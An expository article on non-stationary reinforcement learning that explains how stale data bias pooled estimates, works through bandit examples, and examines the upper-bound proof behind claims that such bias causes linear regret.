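# Why stale estimates become biased when an environment changes between episodes, and how regret scales with that bias

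## Changing environments, pooled estimates and regret

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, finds out by trial which actions bring reward. The learner estimates how good each action is from past observations, acts on the estimates, and refines them with what it observes next. Most of the theory assumes a stationary environment, one whose rewards and probabilities stay the same throughout learning. Every past observation is then evidence about the present, and the learner does well to average all of them. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, list advertising auctions, pricing, traffic management and inventory control among the settings where this assumption fails. After a change, an average over all past data mixes observations of the old and new environments, so its expected value differs from the current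 true value by an amount called bias. Theorists measure what the learner loses through its decisions as regret, the reward it gives up against a stated comparator, and study how regret grows with the bias.

### Bandits and Markov decision processes

The simplest model is the multi-armed bandit. In each of T rounds, the learner picks one of A actions, or arms, and observes a reward for that arm alone. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives the example of a commuter who chooses a route to work each day without knowing the travel times. Suppose there are two routes, a bridge and a tunnel, and the reward is 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late. Each route's mean reward is then its probability of getting the commuter to work on time, which the commuter doesn't know. Each morning the commuter sees the result of only the route taken, so the only way to check on a route that looks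 worse is to take it.

In a bandit model of a commute, the choice on Monday does not affect what the commuter can do next. A Markov decision process (MDP) includes such consequences. The commute becomes an MDP when junctions are states and the roads leaving them are actions. *An Online Learning Framework for Energy-Efficient Navigation of Electric Vehicles* (2020) presents both views of route choice. When the learner takes action a in state s, it receives a reward with mean r(s,a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). The same turn can lead to different junctions because a closed lane may force a diversion. A policy fixes an action for each state, and its value is the average total reward from a given start.

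In the episodic version of the model, the learner plays K episodes of H steps each, so T = KH, and every episode begins again from a start state. A bandit is the special case with one state and H = 1. In the average-reward version, the learner moves through one unbroken sequence of T steps. Bounds for that version usually contain the diameter D, the longest expected time to get from one state to another under the fastest policy for that pair.

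### Estimates from counts

A learner that does not know r and p can estimate them by counting. Let N(s,a) be the number of times it has taken action a in state s. Its estimate of r(s,a) is the average reward over those N(s,a) times, and its estimate of p(s′|s,a) is the fraction of them in which the next state was s′. For example, a commuter who has turned left at a junction 50 times, reaching the bridge 40 times and a diversion 10 times, estimates the two probabilities as 0.8 and 0.2. A pooled estimate gives all past data equal weight, regardless of age.

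A learner that always took the action with the highest estimate could go wrong early and stay wrong, since two late arrivals in the first week might put it off the tunnel for good. Many algorithms therefore add a confidence bonus, an amount that shrinks as data accumulate and makes little-tried actions look attractive. In the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), as Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, write it, the learner picks the arm with the largest value of

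$$\hat{\mu}(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n(a)}},$$

where $\hat{\mu}(a)$ is the average reward of arm a so far and n(a) the number of times the learner has chosen it. For T = 10,000 the bonus is 1.36 after 10 tries, 0.43 after 100 and 0.14 after 1,000. A route with an average of 0.6 after 100 tries scores 1.03, a route with 0.8 after 1,000 tries scores 0.94, and the learner goes back to the first one for another look.

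The bonus contains a square root because the chance error of an average of n observations shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a bonus of almost the same form by requiring that each arm's score exceed its true mean with probability close to 1. The arm that the learner picks then has a score at least as high as the best arm's true mean. As *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) notes, the picked arm's shortfall can be no larger than the width of its confidence interval, the range of means that the data leave plausible. This reasoning requires the n observations to share one mean. The count n(a) still includes observations from before a change, so the bonus can be tiny while the average is far from the arm's current mean.

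UCRL, an algorithm for average-reward MDPs, applies the same optimism to whole environments. It considers all MDPs whose rewards and transition probabilities are close enough to the estimates, finds the policy that would earn the most in the most favourable of them, and follows that policy until the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. Ortner, Gajane and Auer (2019), in *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, call each stretch with one policy an "episode". Unlike the H-step runs above, these episodes have no fixed length, and the state is not reset between them.

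### Change within an episode and change between episodes

The word "non-stationary" is also ambiguous. In much of the episodic literature, including *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) and *UCB Momentum Q-learning* (Ménard, Domingues and colleagues, 2021), it describes transition probabilities that depend on the step h within the episode. For example, traffic at twenty past eight is heavier at the commuter's third junction than at the first, and this is equally true every morning. A learner can handle this by keeping separate counts for each step. The probabilities behind each count are then the same in every episode, so pooling observations across episodes introduces no bias from change. However, the learner has H times as many probabilities to estimate. According to the bounds that Domingues and colleagues prove, this raises the least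 achievable worst-case regret by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$, from order $\sqrt{H^2SAK}$ to order $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$, where S is the number of states, but does not change how regret grows with K.

Change between episodes does more damage than variation that repeats in every episode. If the bridge loses a lane in March, counts pooled from February to April are accurate for neither February nor April. Observations made before the latest change are stale data. Bui, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *Q-Learning with Shift-Aware Upper Confidence Bound in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot whose routes become more or less slippery with the weather. The paper builds on Q-learning with confidence bonuses, which has a guarantee for probabilities that vary by step but repeat in every episode. The guarantee does not cover a shift at a particular episode, after which the algorithm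 may keep exploiting its old policy.

A paper's indices are a better guide than its author list to which sense of "non-stationary" it uses. Domingues, Ménard, Kaufmann and Valko wrote the 2020 paper on step-dependent probabilities, and all four also co-wrote *A Kernel-Based Approach to Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (2021), where the environment may change between episodes. A transition probability indexed by h alone varies only by step, while one indexed by both k and h can also vary by episode. Data become stale only when the probabilities vary with k.

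### Jumps and drift

An environment can change between episodes in a few jumps or by steady drift, and theorists have a measure for each. For jumps, they use L, the number of points at which some reward or transition probability changes. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) instead counts the stationary segments, of which there are L + 1.

For drift, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, put a budget on the total variation

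$$V = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_a \left|\mu_{t+1}(a) - \mu_t(a)\right|,$$

where $\mu_t(a)$ is the mean reward of arm a in round t. The budget limits how far the means may move in total and leaves open how they move. If the bridge's chance of an on-time arrival falls from 0.9 to 0.3 overnight, then L = 1 and V = 0.6. If it falls by 0.001 on each of 600 mornings, V is still 0.6 but L is 600.

For MDPs, Ortner and colleagues add up the largest changes in mean rewards and, separately, the largest changes in transition probabilities. They prove that the best achievable average reward changes by no more than the first sum plus D times the second. D appears because a learner sent to the wrong state can lose the time it needs to get back. In the episodic setting, *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sums the changes from each episode to the next, so an environment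 whose probabilities differ by step but are the same in every episode has V = 0.

### Regret against a moving comparator

Once the best action can change, the choice of comparator matters. Dynamic regret compares the learner with the best policy for the environment as it stands in each episode. For a bandit it is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\max_a \mu_t(a) - \mu_t(a_t)\right),$$

where $a_t$ is the arm that the learner chose in round t. For an episodic MDP it is

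$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(v_k^{*}(s_1^k) - v_k^{\pi_k}(s_1^k)\right),$$

where $s_1^k$ is the start state of episode k, $v_k^{*}$ the value of the best policy for that episode and $v_k^{\pi_k}$ the value of the policy that the learner used. Static regret replaces the moving comparator with the one fixed policy that does best over all K episodes together.

A commuter chooses between a bridge and a tunnel on 200 mornings. The bridge succeeds with probability 0.9 on the first 100 and 0.3 on the rest, and the tunnel with probability 0.5 throughout. Always taking the bridge brings 120 on-time arrivals on average, always taking the tunnel 100, and switching at the right moment 140. A commuter who always takes the bridge therefore has a static regret of zero and a dynamic regret of 20. Static regret does not detect the failure that stale data cause, and Besbes and colleagues note that the gap between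 the two comparators can grow in proportion to T. *Dynamic Regret of Policy Optimization in Non-stationary Environments* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2020) shows that dynamic regret is always at least as large as static regret, because a sum of separate maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the sum. The two are equal when one policy is best in every episode.

Dynamic regret is a demanding standard. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) repeats the objection that it can push designers towards too much exploration, and studies learners that need only find an arm above a fixed threshold. Qian and Wei (2026) prove in *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* that no algorithm attains the best rate for both static and dynamic regret against an adversary that reacts to the learner's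 choices. Algorithms built for dynamic regret typically discard the old data that algorithms built for static regret keep.

### How fast regret grows

Theorists state regret by its rate of growth in T, usually without constants. The table gives three rates, with the last row calculated for a commuter who keeps taking the bridge after the change halfway through.

| Growth | Regret at T = 10,000 | Regret at T = 1,000,000 | Average loss per round |
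|---|---|---|---|
| Square root, $\sqrt{T}$ | 100 | 1,000 | falls from 0.01 to 0.001 |
| $T^{2/3}$ | 464 | 10,000 | falls from 0.046 to 0.01 |
| Linear, here 0.1 × T | 1,000 | 100,000 | stays at 0.1 |

With either of the first two rates, the average regret per round tends to zero, so the learner eventually does almost as well as its comparator. This does not happen when regret is linear, because the average regret then stays above zero.

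In a fixed environment, UCB has regret of order $\sqrt{AT}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm has a better worst case. With L jumps, the best possible dynamic regret is of order $\sqrt{(L+1)AT}$. With a variation budget V, Besbes and colleagues prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order $(AV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ in some environment, and they give an algorithm that matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor in A. If V grows in proportion to T, worst-case regret is linear in T for every algorithm.

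The better measure of change depends on how the environment changes. For two routes, a million rounds and a single fall from 0.9 to 0.3, the formula in L gives 2,000 and the formula in V about 10,600. If the same fall happens in a million tiny steps, the formula in V still gives about 10,600, but the formula in L gives 1.4 million, more than the learner could lose. The exponent 2/3 is due in large part to noise in the rewards. Zhang shows that without noise, the least achievable regret for V ≥ 1 is of order $\sqrt{AVT}$, capped at T. Some regret remains even without noise, because an arm the learner is not using can become the best one without affecting the rewards the learner sees.

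"Linear" regret can mean regret that grows linearly with the number of rounds, T, or with the size of the bias, b. If a bias of size b adds about b to regret in every round, total regret is about bT, so doubling the bias doubles the regret. For b = 0.01, bT is 100 at T = 10,000, the same as $\sqrt{T}$, but at a million rounds it is ten times $\sqrt{T}$. A small bias may therefore do no visible harm in a short experiment.

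In the kernel paper, Domingues and colleagues write that algorithms which do not address the bias "will suffer a linear regret" that depends on its magnitude, and they cite Ortner and colleagues. Mao and colleagues cite the same work but write only that a standard algorithm "might" incur linear regret. The weaker wording fits the evidence better, because Ortner and colleagues prove an upper bound on their algorithm's regret, and actual regret can be well below an upper bound. Showing that linear regret occurs requires either a lower bound, which proves that regret must reach a certain size in at least one environment, or a direct calculation for a particular learner and a particular change.

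## A direct calculation: what old data do to an average

Suppose that a learner estimates one quantity, such as the mean reward of an action, and that the quantity jumps once. The learner has $n_0$ observations from before the jump, with mean $\mu_0$, and n from after it, with mean $\mu_1 = \mu_0 + c$. The expected value of the pooled average is then

$$\frac{n_0\mu_0 + n\mu_1}{n_0+n} = \mu_1 - c\,\frac{n_0}{n_0+n}.$$

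The size of the bias is therefore the size of the change times the stale share of the data. Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026), in *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points*, use the same kind of average for any number of changes, weighting each past value in proportion to how long it lasted.

The stale share shrinks slowly. With $n_0$ old observations, it is a half after $n_0$ new ones, a tenth after $9n_0$ and a hundredth after $99n_0$. A commuter with 100 mornings of old data on the bridge needs 900 new mornings to reduce the bias to a tenth of the change. Less noisy rewards would not speed this up, because the formula has no noise term. In a weighted average, the stale share is the fraction of the total weight on old observations, which sliding windows and discounting both reduce.

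If the quantity drifts, the bias is the average of its past values minus its current value. A commuter who takes the bridge on all 600 mornings of its slow decline from 0.9 to 0.3 ends with an average of about 0.6, which is 0.3 too high. The bias grows every morning despite the new observations, and always equals about half the fall so far. Zhang proves that, for any pattern of drift, an average differs from the current mean by at most the usual margin for chance error plus twice the largest movement of the mean over the period. Half of the second term covers the bias. The other half is needed because drift can mask some of the noise when the algorithm estimates how noisy the rewards are.

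The formula treats the counts $n_0$ and $n$ as fixed in advance, as they are for a learner that samples on a schedule. Most bandit algorithms choose what to sample based on past rewards, which biases an average even when the environment doesn't change.

*Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) shows that an arm's average tends to come out too low even when the environment doesn't change. The learner stops trying an arm after a run of bad luck, so the average stays low. After a run of good luck, it keeps trying the arm, and the new rewards bring the average back down. This bias shrinks as data accumulate. It comes from noise, so it doesn't appear in the worked examples below, where rewards are constant.

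### Adding up the bias

Over N further observations, the sizes of the bias add up to about

$$|c|\,n_0\ln\!\left(1+\frac{N}{n_0}\right).$$

If the learner makes one observation per round and the change comes halfway, then $n_0 = N = T/2$ and the sum is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot |c|T$, or about 0.35|c|T. The sum is largest, about 0.37|c|T, when the change comes after about 37% of the rounds.

These sums grow linearly in T only because the stretch of stale data lengthens with T. If a change of 0.6 always comes after 500 rounds, the sum is about 208 at T = 1,000 and about 2,280 at T = 1,000,000, so it grows only about elevenfold when the horizon is a thousand times longer. Repeated changes make the growth linear again. If the value alternates between two levels every 500 rounds, the pooled average settles near the midpoint and is wrong by about |c|/2 in every round from then on.

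Whether the summed bias counts as regret depends on the task. In *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning*, Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026) study a learner that predicts a changing mean and define regret as the sum of its absolute errors. The expected absolute error is at least the size of the bias, so the summed bias is a lower bound on expected regret, and doubling the change doubles that bound. Their paper on multiple change points uses squared errors instead. The squared bias adds up to $c^2 n_0N/(n_0+N)$, which is $c^2T/4$ for a change halfway, so doubling the change quadruples the loss from bias. They justify the square with a ride-hailing platform, where the loss from sending too many or too few drivers to an area grows roughly with the square of the error in forecast demand.

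A learner that chooses actions doesn't pay for errors in its estimates. It pays only when an error leads it to the wrong action.

### A worked example with two actions

Each episode consists of one choice between two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 2 gives 0.2 for the first 500 episodes and 0.8 after that. The learner takes the action with the higher pooled average reward, except that it tries action 2 in every tenth episode.

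By episode 500 the learner has tried action 2 fifty times, and its average is 0.2. After m further tries the average is

$$\frac{50\times 0.2 + m\times 0.8}{50+m} = 0.2 + 0.6\,\frac{m}{50+m}.$$

| Episode | New tries of action 2 | Its pooled average | Bias | Loss since the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 600 | 10 | 0.30 | −0.50 | 27 |
| 750 | 25 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 67.5 |
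| 900 | 40 | 0.47 | −0.33 | 108 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.50 | −0.30 | 135 |

The average for action 2 doesn't catch up with the average for action 1 until episode 1,000. Between the change and then, the learner takes action 1 in nine episodes out of ten and loses 0.3 each time, for a total loss of 450 × 0.3 = 135. It also lost 15 before the change, by trying action 2 fifty times when action 1 was better. Its dynamic regret over the 1,000 episodes is therefore 150. If action 2 had stayed at 0.2, the regret would have been 30.

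Doubling the horizon to 2,000 episodes, with the change after 1,000, doubles both the number of stale observations and the loss. The learner enters the second half with 100 stale observations and loses 0.3 in each of 900 episodes, for a total of 270. If the change stays at episode 500 while the horizon grows, the loss eventually stops growing. The 51st new try, in episode 1,010, lifts the average above 0.5, and the learner switches permanently after losing less than 138.

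The loss per episode stays at 0.3 while the bias falls from 0.6 to 0.3, so the loss does not shrink with the bias. The total loss also doesn't depend on the size of the change, provided the horizon is long enough for the learner to correct itself. If action 2 rises only to 0.6, the learner needs 150 new tries, which take 1,500 episodes, and it loses 0.1 in 1,350 of them, for a total of 135 again. If action 2 rises to 1, the learner needs 30 tries and loses 0.5 in 270 episodes, which is also 135. A larger improvement increases the loss per episode, but it reduces the number of episodes needed to outweigh the old record by the same factor.

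### How often the learner tries the action

In the example, the learner needs as many new observations of action 2 as it has old ones, because action 2 was as far below action 1 before the change as it is above it afterwards. If the sampling rate stays the same, correcting the average takes as many episodes as came before the change. A higher constant rate doesn't shorten this time. A learner that tries action 2 in every hundredth episode has 5 old observations and needs 5 new ones, which takes 500 episodes, the same as before.

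Mendelson and Tadmor use this arithmetic in a worst-case proof for ε-greedy, a learner that explores at random with a fixed probability. In their example, one action gives a reward of 0 before the change and 1 after it, while another always gives 0.5. After B rewards of 0 and y rewards of 1, the first action's average is y/(B+y), which stays below 0.5 until y reaches B. If the periods before and after the change are equally long, the number of exploratory tries has the same distribution in each, so at least half the time the new tries do not outnumber the old.

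A learner takes longer to correct its estimates if it explores less over time, as algorithms for fixed environments usually do. The next table shows the episode at which the learner corrects for a change at episode 500, using the example's payoffs and exploration schedules fixed in advance.

| Tries of action 2 by episode t | Learner switches at about episode |
|---|---|
| Proportional to t | 1,000 |
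| Proportional to $\sqrt{t}$ | 2,000 |
| Proportional to ln t | 250,000 |
| None after the change | Never |

The third row follows from ln(500²) = 2 ln 500, which means the number of tries doubles only when the episode number is squared. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2025) points out that UCB tries inferior arms at this logarithmic rate in a fixed environment, and is therefore slow to notice when one of them has improved. UCB can recover faster than the table suggests, because good results raise an arm's score and UCB then tries it more often.

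In the last row the estimate is frozen at 0.2, so its bias stays at −0.6 and the learner loses 0.3 in every episode. Regret is therefore linear in T, even though the change came at a fixed early date. Explore-then-commit behaves the same way because it tries every action a set number of times and then keeps choosing the one that did best. Such a change just after the trial period gives it linear regret.

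The remedy is to keep trying actions that look bad. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019) suggests trying every arm about once in $\sqrt{AT/L}$ rounds. For two arms, one change and a million rounds, that is about once in 1,400 rounds. Each try loses reward if the arm really is worse.

### When the favoured action gets worse

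The rewards can also be reversed, so that action 2 yields 0.8 for 500 episodes and 0.2 after that, while the learner tries action 1 in every tenth episode. By the time of the change, the learner has taken action 2 in 450 episodes. It needs another 450 rewards of 0.2 to bring that action's average down to 0.5, and each adds 0.3 to its regret, for a total of 135 over 500 episodes. With a pooled average and a constant rate of exploration, a favoured action that gets worse causes the same regret as a neglected one that gets better.

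The two cases differ once exploration stops. A learner that always takes the action with the higher average keeps observing that action, so if it gets worse, the learner corrects itself after 450 episodes. If the other action gets better instead, the learner never observes the improvement. Discarding old data also helps more when the chosen action gets worse, because each episode adds a new observation of it.

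*Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (Seznec et al., 2018) studies arms whose rewards can only fall, and only when the learner uses them, as when users tire of a recommendation. An arm's rewards therefore cannot change while the learner isn't using it. The paper's algorithm compares the arms first on their most recent rewards and then over longer and longer windows. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{AT}$ up to a logarithmic factor, the same as in a fixed environment. This result depends on using recent data, and a pooled average would not achieve it.

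### What an error of size b can cost

Let every estimate $\hat\mu(a)$ be within b of the true value $\mu(a)$. Let $a^*$ be the best action and $\hat a$ the one with the highest estimate, which the learner takes. The loss is

$$\mu(a^*)-\mu(\hat a) = \big[\mu(a^*)-\hat\mu(a^*)\big] + \big[\hat\mu(a^*)-\hat\mu(\hat a)\big] + \big[\hat\mu(\hat a)-\mu(\hat a)\big].$$

The first and last brackets are at most b. The middle one is at most zero, because $\hat a$ has the highest estimate. The loss is therefore at most 2b per choice. If the best action leads every other by more than 2b, the loss is zero, because any wrong choice would lose more than 2b. *Reducing Exploration of Dying Arms in Mortal Bandits* (2019) contains another form of the same rule, in which a worse arm can look better only if at least one of the two estimates is off by more than half the gap.

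For a fixed gap, the possible loss jumps from zero to the full gap once the errors are large enough to reverse the ranking of the actions. If two actions are 0.3 apart, errors of up to 0.14 in each estimate cause no loss, while errors of 0.16 or 0.5 can cause a loss of 0.3 per choice. The possible loss is proportional to b only when the gap is unknown and we assume the worst one, which is just under 2b. Over T rounds, this worst case adds up to nearly 2bT, so worst-case regret is linear in the size of the bias.

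The rule can be far too pessimistic because it assumes that the errors point in opposite directions. If a snowstorm lowers the on-time chance of both routes by 0.2, both pooled averages are 0.2 too high and the commuter still picks the right route. In the example with two actions, only one estimate is wrong, so the learner picks the wrong action only while the bias is at least the full gap of 0.3. If action 2's mean had risen from 0.2 to only 0.45, its average would have been 0.25 too low at first, but this would have caused no regret because action 1 would still have been best.

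*Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2023) makes the same point about errors that come from a wrong model. Two arms pay 20 and 3, and the learner wrongly assumes that the first pays exactly three times as much as the second. Its best fit is off by 2.75, but the gap is 17 and it always picks the right arm. It also picks the right arm when the arms pay 20 and 18, where the best fit is off by 8.5 and the gap is only 2, because the wrong assumption favours the better arm. The paper notes that for other rewards with errors of the same size, regret grows in proportion to both the error and T. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) assumes instead that each action's error is at most a fixed fraction of its gap. The best action then has no error, and no other action can appear better.

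The rule also applies to episodes of H steps when only the rewards are uncertain. If each estimated reward is within b of its true value, the estimated value of any policy is within Hb of its true value, so choosing the policy with the highest estimate gives regret of at most 2Hb per episode. Over K episodes, with T = HK, the total is again at most 2bT.

### Mixtures of two environments

Ortner and colleagues show that for a given number of visits to a state-action pair, the expected pooled estimate of its transition probabilities is the average of the true probabilities at those visits. If a turn led to the bridge with probability 0.8 before a change and 0.2 after it, equal amounts of old and new data give an expected estimate of 0.5, which was never the true probability.

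A pooled mean reward lies between the old value and the new one, but the value of a route computed from pooled transition probabilities can fall outside that range. Suppose a route uses two crossings in a row, and the first was open only before the change while the second has been open only since, so the route has never worked. With 50 observations of each crossing from before the change and 50 from after it, the pooled estimate for each is 0.5, and the learner's model gives the route a success rate of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the alternative works one time in five, the learner takes the route that always fails. This estimate falls to 0.2 only after 25 more failures at the first crossing.

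The proportions of the mixture also vary across state-action pairs. A pair the learner has visited often since the change has a nearly current estimate, while one it has stopped visiting keeps the old probabilities. The model can therefore combine the new version of one road with the old version of another. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020) show in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* that a model built from such averages can have a far larger diameter than any environment the learner has faced.

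## Upper-bound proofs: where the linear term comes from

Several papers state the link between bias and linear regret as a general result and cite a source for it. Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines (2023), in *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-Point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, write that learners that assume a constant environment "suffer a linear regret that scales with the norm of the bias". They credit this to Ortner and colleagues, whose 2019 paper they date to 2020. Domingues and colleagues had already said nearly the same thing in the kernel paper, with the same citation.

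Both passages list the same three papers on changing environments, explain that estimates become biased when the environment changes between episodes, state that regret is linear, and then turn to sliding windows and restarts. But Domingues and colleagues state the result only for a learner that does nothing about the bias. Alami and colleagues omit this condition and write that Ortner and colleagues "show" the result. Read literally, the claim without this condition applies even to the algorithms in the three cited papers, which were all designed to cope with change.

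Neither paper names a theorem. The claim may come from a remark by Ortner and colleagues that the regret of their algorithm without restarts "contains a term that is linear in the number of steps". The remark refers to an upper-bound theorem, so the linear term is part of the bound.

### The learner in the theorem

The theorem concerns a modified version of UCRL. Like the original, it plans with the most favourable environment that is close enough to its pooled estimates. But it knows in advance how much the environment will change in total, and it widens its definition of "close enough" by that amount. Ortner and colleagues measure the change with two totals, V_r for rewards and V_p for transition probabilities. Let $u_t$ be the largest change in any mean reward between step t and the next step, and $w_t$ the largest L1 distance between the transition probabilities of any one state-action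 pair at those two steps. The totals are then

$$V_r = u_1+u_2+\dots+u_{T-1}, \qquad V_p = w_1+w_2+\dots+w_{T-1}.$$

The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences in probability over all possible next states. If a turn leads to the bridge with probability 0.8 and to a diversion with probability 0.2, and the two probabilities then swap, the L1 distance is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. The largest possible distance is 2.

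Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the comparator is the best policy for the whole run of T steps, which may switch whenever the environment does. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of the modified learner is at most

$$32DS\sqrt{AT\ln\frac{8SAT^3}{\delta}} \;+\; 2T\,(V_r + D\,V_p).$$

The part with the square root is the noise term, and the rest is the variation term. The noise term covers chance errors in the estimates, and UCRL's regret bound has a term of the same form in a fixed environment. The variation term is zero if nothing changes. For any fixed amount of change, it grows in proportion to T.

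### From old data to lost reward

The proof starts from the expected pooled estimate, which is an average of past transition probabilities. The total change between any two dates is at most V_p, so each past distribution, and therefore their average, is within V_p of the current one. If the learner has equal amounts of data from before and after the swap at the turn, that average is 0.6 from the current distribution, half of V_p. The proof ignores what share of the data is stale and allows for an error of V_p at every step, even before anything has changed.

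Widening the set of environments keeps the learner optimistic. With probability close to 1, the widened set contains the true environment of every step, including future steps. The average reward that the learner predicts for the environment it chooses from this set is then at least as high as the best policy can achieve, apart from a constant of at most D over the whole run. The regret is therefore at most the difference between the total reward the learner predicts and the total it gets, plus that constant.

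That difference depends on how far the environment model the learner selects can be from the true environment. Apart from noise, the true transition probabilities lie within V_p of the pooled estimate, and the selected model's lie within V_p of it because of the widening. The two are therefore at most 2V_p apart, and at most 2V_r apart for rewards, which gives the factor 2 in the variation term.

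A perturbation lemma then converts distance into lost reward. Suppose a policy is the best one for a model, where it earns ρ per step on average. The learner follows it for T steps in an environment whose mean rewards differ from the model's by at most $\Delta_r$ and whose transition probabilities differ by at most $\Delta_p$ in L1 distance. Apart from chance fluctuations, its total reward falls short of Tρ by at most

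$$T\,(\Delta_r + \Lambda\,\Delta_p),$$

where Λ measures how much the choice of starting state matters in the model. Ortner and colleagues show that Λ is at most D for the modified learner. Substituting 2V_r and 2V_p gives the variation term.

The noise term comes from the same lemma. The random error of an estimate after N visits is of order $\sqrt{S/N}$, and these errors add up to order $S\sqrt{AT}$ over all visits. Multiplying by D gives the square-root expression. Each policy change adds at most another D, but UCRL changes policy rarely, at most 71 times in a million steps with two states and two actions.

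### The bias function and the factor D

The quantity Λ is the span of the bias function, the difference between its highest and lowest values. The bias function λ gives the relative advantage, in total reward, of starting in one state and not another. For a policy with mean reward r(s) in state s and average reward ρ, it satisfies

$$\rho + \lambda(s) = r(s) + \sum_{s'} p(s'|s)\,\lambda(s').$$

A robot earns 1 for every step on a road and nothing in the ditch beside it. At each step in the ditch, it has a one in ten chance of climbing out, so getting out takes ten steps on average. If the robot never slips, its average reward on the road is 1 and the road is worth 10 more than the ditch, so the span is 10. The diameter is also 10 if the robot can drive into the ditch on purpose.

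Now suppose the learner's model has no slipping, but the robot in fact slips into the ditch in one out of every hundred steps on the road. Its average reward is 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91 per step, about 0.09 less than the model predicts. If the learner had instead overestimated the reward by 0.01, the loss would have been only 0.01 per step. The lemma bounds the loss from slipping by 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. The L1 distance is 0.02 because it counts both the 0.01 drop in the probability of staying on the road and the 0.01 rise in the probability of entering the ditch.

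The span cannot exceed D because a learner can get from any state to any other in D steps on average, giving up at most 1 unit of reward per step. Ortner and colleagues point to an earlier example in which the best achievable average reward changes by as much as V_r + D V_p allows, so the factor D is unavoidable in a bound on how far the optimum can move. The example does not establish how much reward a particular learner loses when the environment changes.

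The bias function is unrelated to estimation bias, the expected error of an estimate. The robot's bias function has a span of 10 even if the learner knows everything and the environment never changes. Ortner and colleagues use the word "bias" only in connection with the bias function, so a reader who looks in their paper for "the norm of the bias" may find the wrong quantity. The phrase fits the L1 distance between the expected estimate and the true distribution, which the proof bounds by V_p. The variation term contains the product of this distance and the bias function's span, with D standing in for the span. Domingues and colleagues use "bias" for another kind of error, which arises when a learner treats observations of nearby states as if they came from the same state.

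### A learner that ignores the change

The common claim is about learners that do nothing about change, while the modified UCRL knows V_r and V_p and uses them. Ortner and colleagues treat the simpler learner in a discussion at the end of their paper. They set the widening to zero and obtain the bound

$$32\hat{D}S\sqrt{AT\ln\frac{8SAT^3}{\delta}} \;+\; 2T\,(V_r + D\,V_p).$$

Without the widening, the set of environments the learner considers may contain none of those it has faced, so the learner can be too pessimistic. Ortner and colleagues prove that the average reward it expects is at most V_r + D V_p below what the modified learner would expect. This shortfall replaces the error that the widening added, so the factor 2 remains.

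The span of the bias function is harder to bound, because the learner may plan with a mixture of old and new environments. The noise term therefore contains $\hat D$ instead of D, where $\hat D$ is the largest diameter of any environment whose transition probabilities are averages of the true ones over some set of dates. The set can differ for each state and action. $\hat D$ is at least D and can be infinite, for example when the mixture cuts two states off from each other, and the bound is then infinite too.

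The sketched proof appears to need $\hat D$ in part of the variation term as well, because the span there also comes from the learner's own model. The proof's steps give T(2V_r + (D + $\hat D$)V_p), but the printed theorem has only D. Both versions are upper bounds, so the difference does not affect whether the theorem can support the common claim.

### The same product in other proofs

Gajane, Ortner and Auer (2018, *A Sliding-Window Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes*) run UCRL on data from only the last W steps. With L changes, their upper bound on regret contains the term 2LW. Stale data leave the window W steps after a change, and the learner never keeps a policy for more than W steps, so one change can affect at most 2W steps. The proof assumes the maximum loss of 1 in each of these steps. The term therefore does not depend on the size of the bias, and a change of 0.01 contributes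 as much as a change of 1. If the window covers all T steps, the term is 2LT.

The proof by Domingues and colleagues follows the bias more closely. Their learner weights each past observation according to its age and its distance from the state and action being estimated. A sliding window of W episodes is a special case. They define an average MDP, whose rewards and transition probabilities are weighted averages of those that applied when the learner collected its data. The error of an old observation is at most the sum of the changes since it was collected. With a sliding window, the estimation bias in any episode is therefore at most the sum of the changes over the last W episodes.

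The confidence bonus would normally keep the learner's estimated values at or above the true optimal values. With biased estimates, they can fall below by as much as the biases over the remaining steps of the episode add up to. Domingues and colleagues add this shortfall to the regret and sum over all episodes. Each change counts in the W episodes that follow it (their proof allows for 2W, though W would do). Apart from constants, the result is

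$$W\,V\,H,$$

where V is the total variation over all episodes and steps. With full pooling, W = K and the term is KVH, which is linear in K for any fixed V. In a fixed environment V is zero, so W can be as large as the designer likes.

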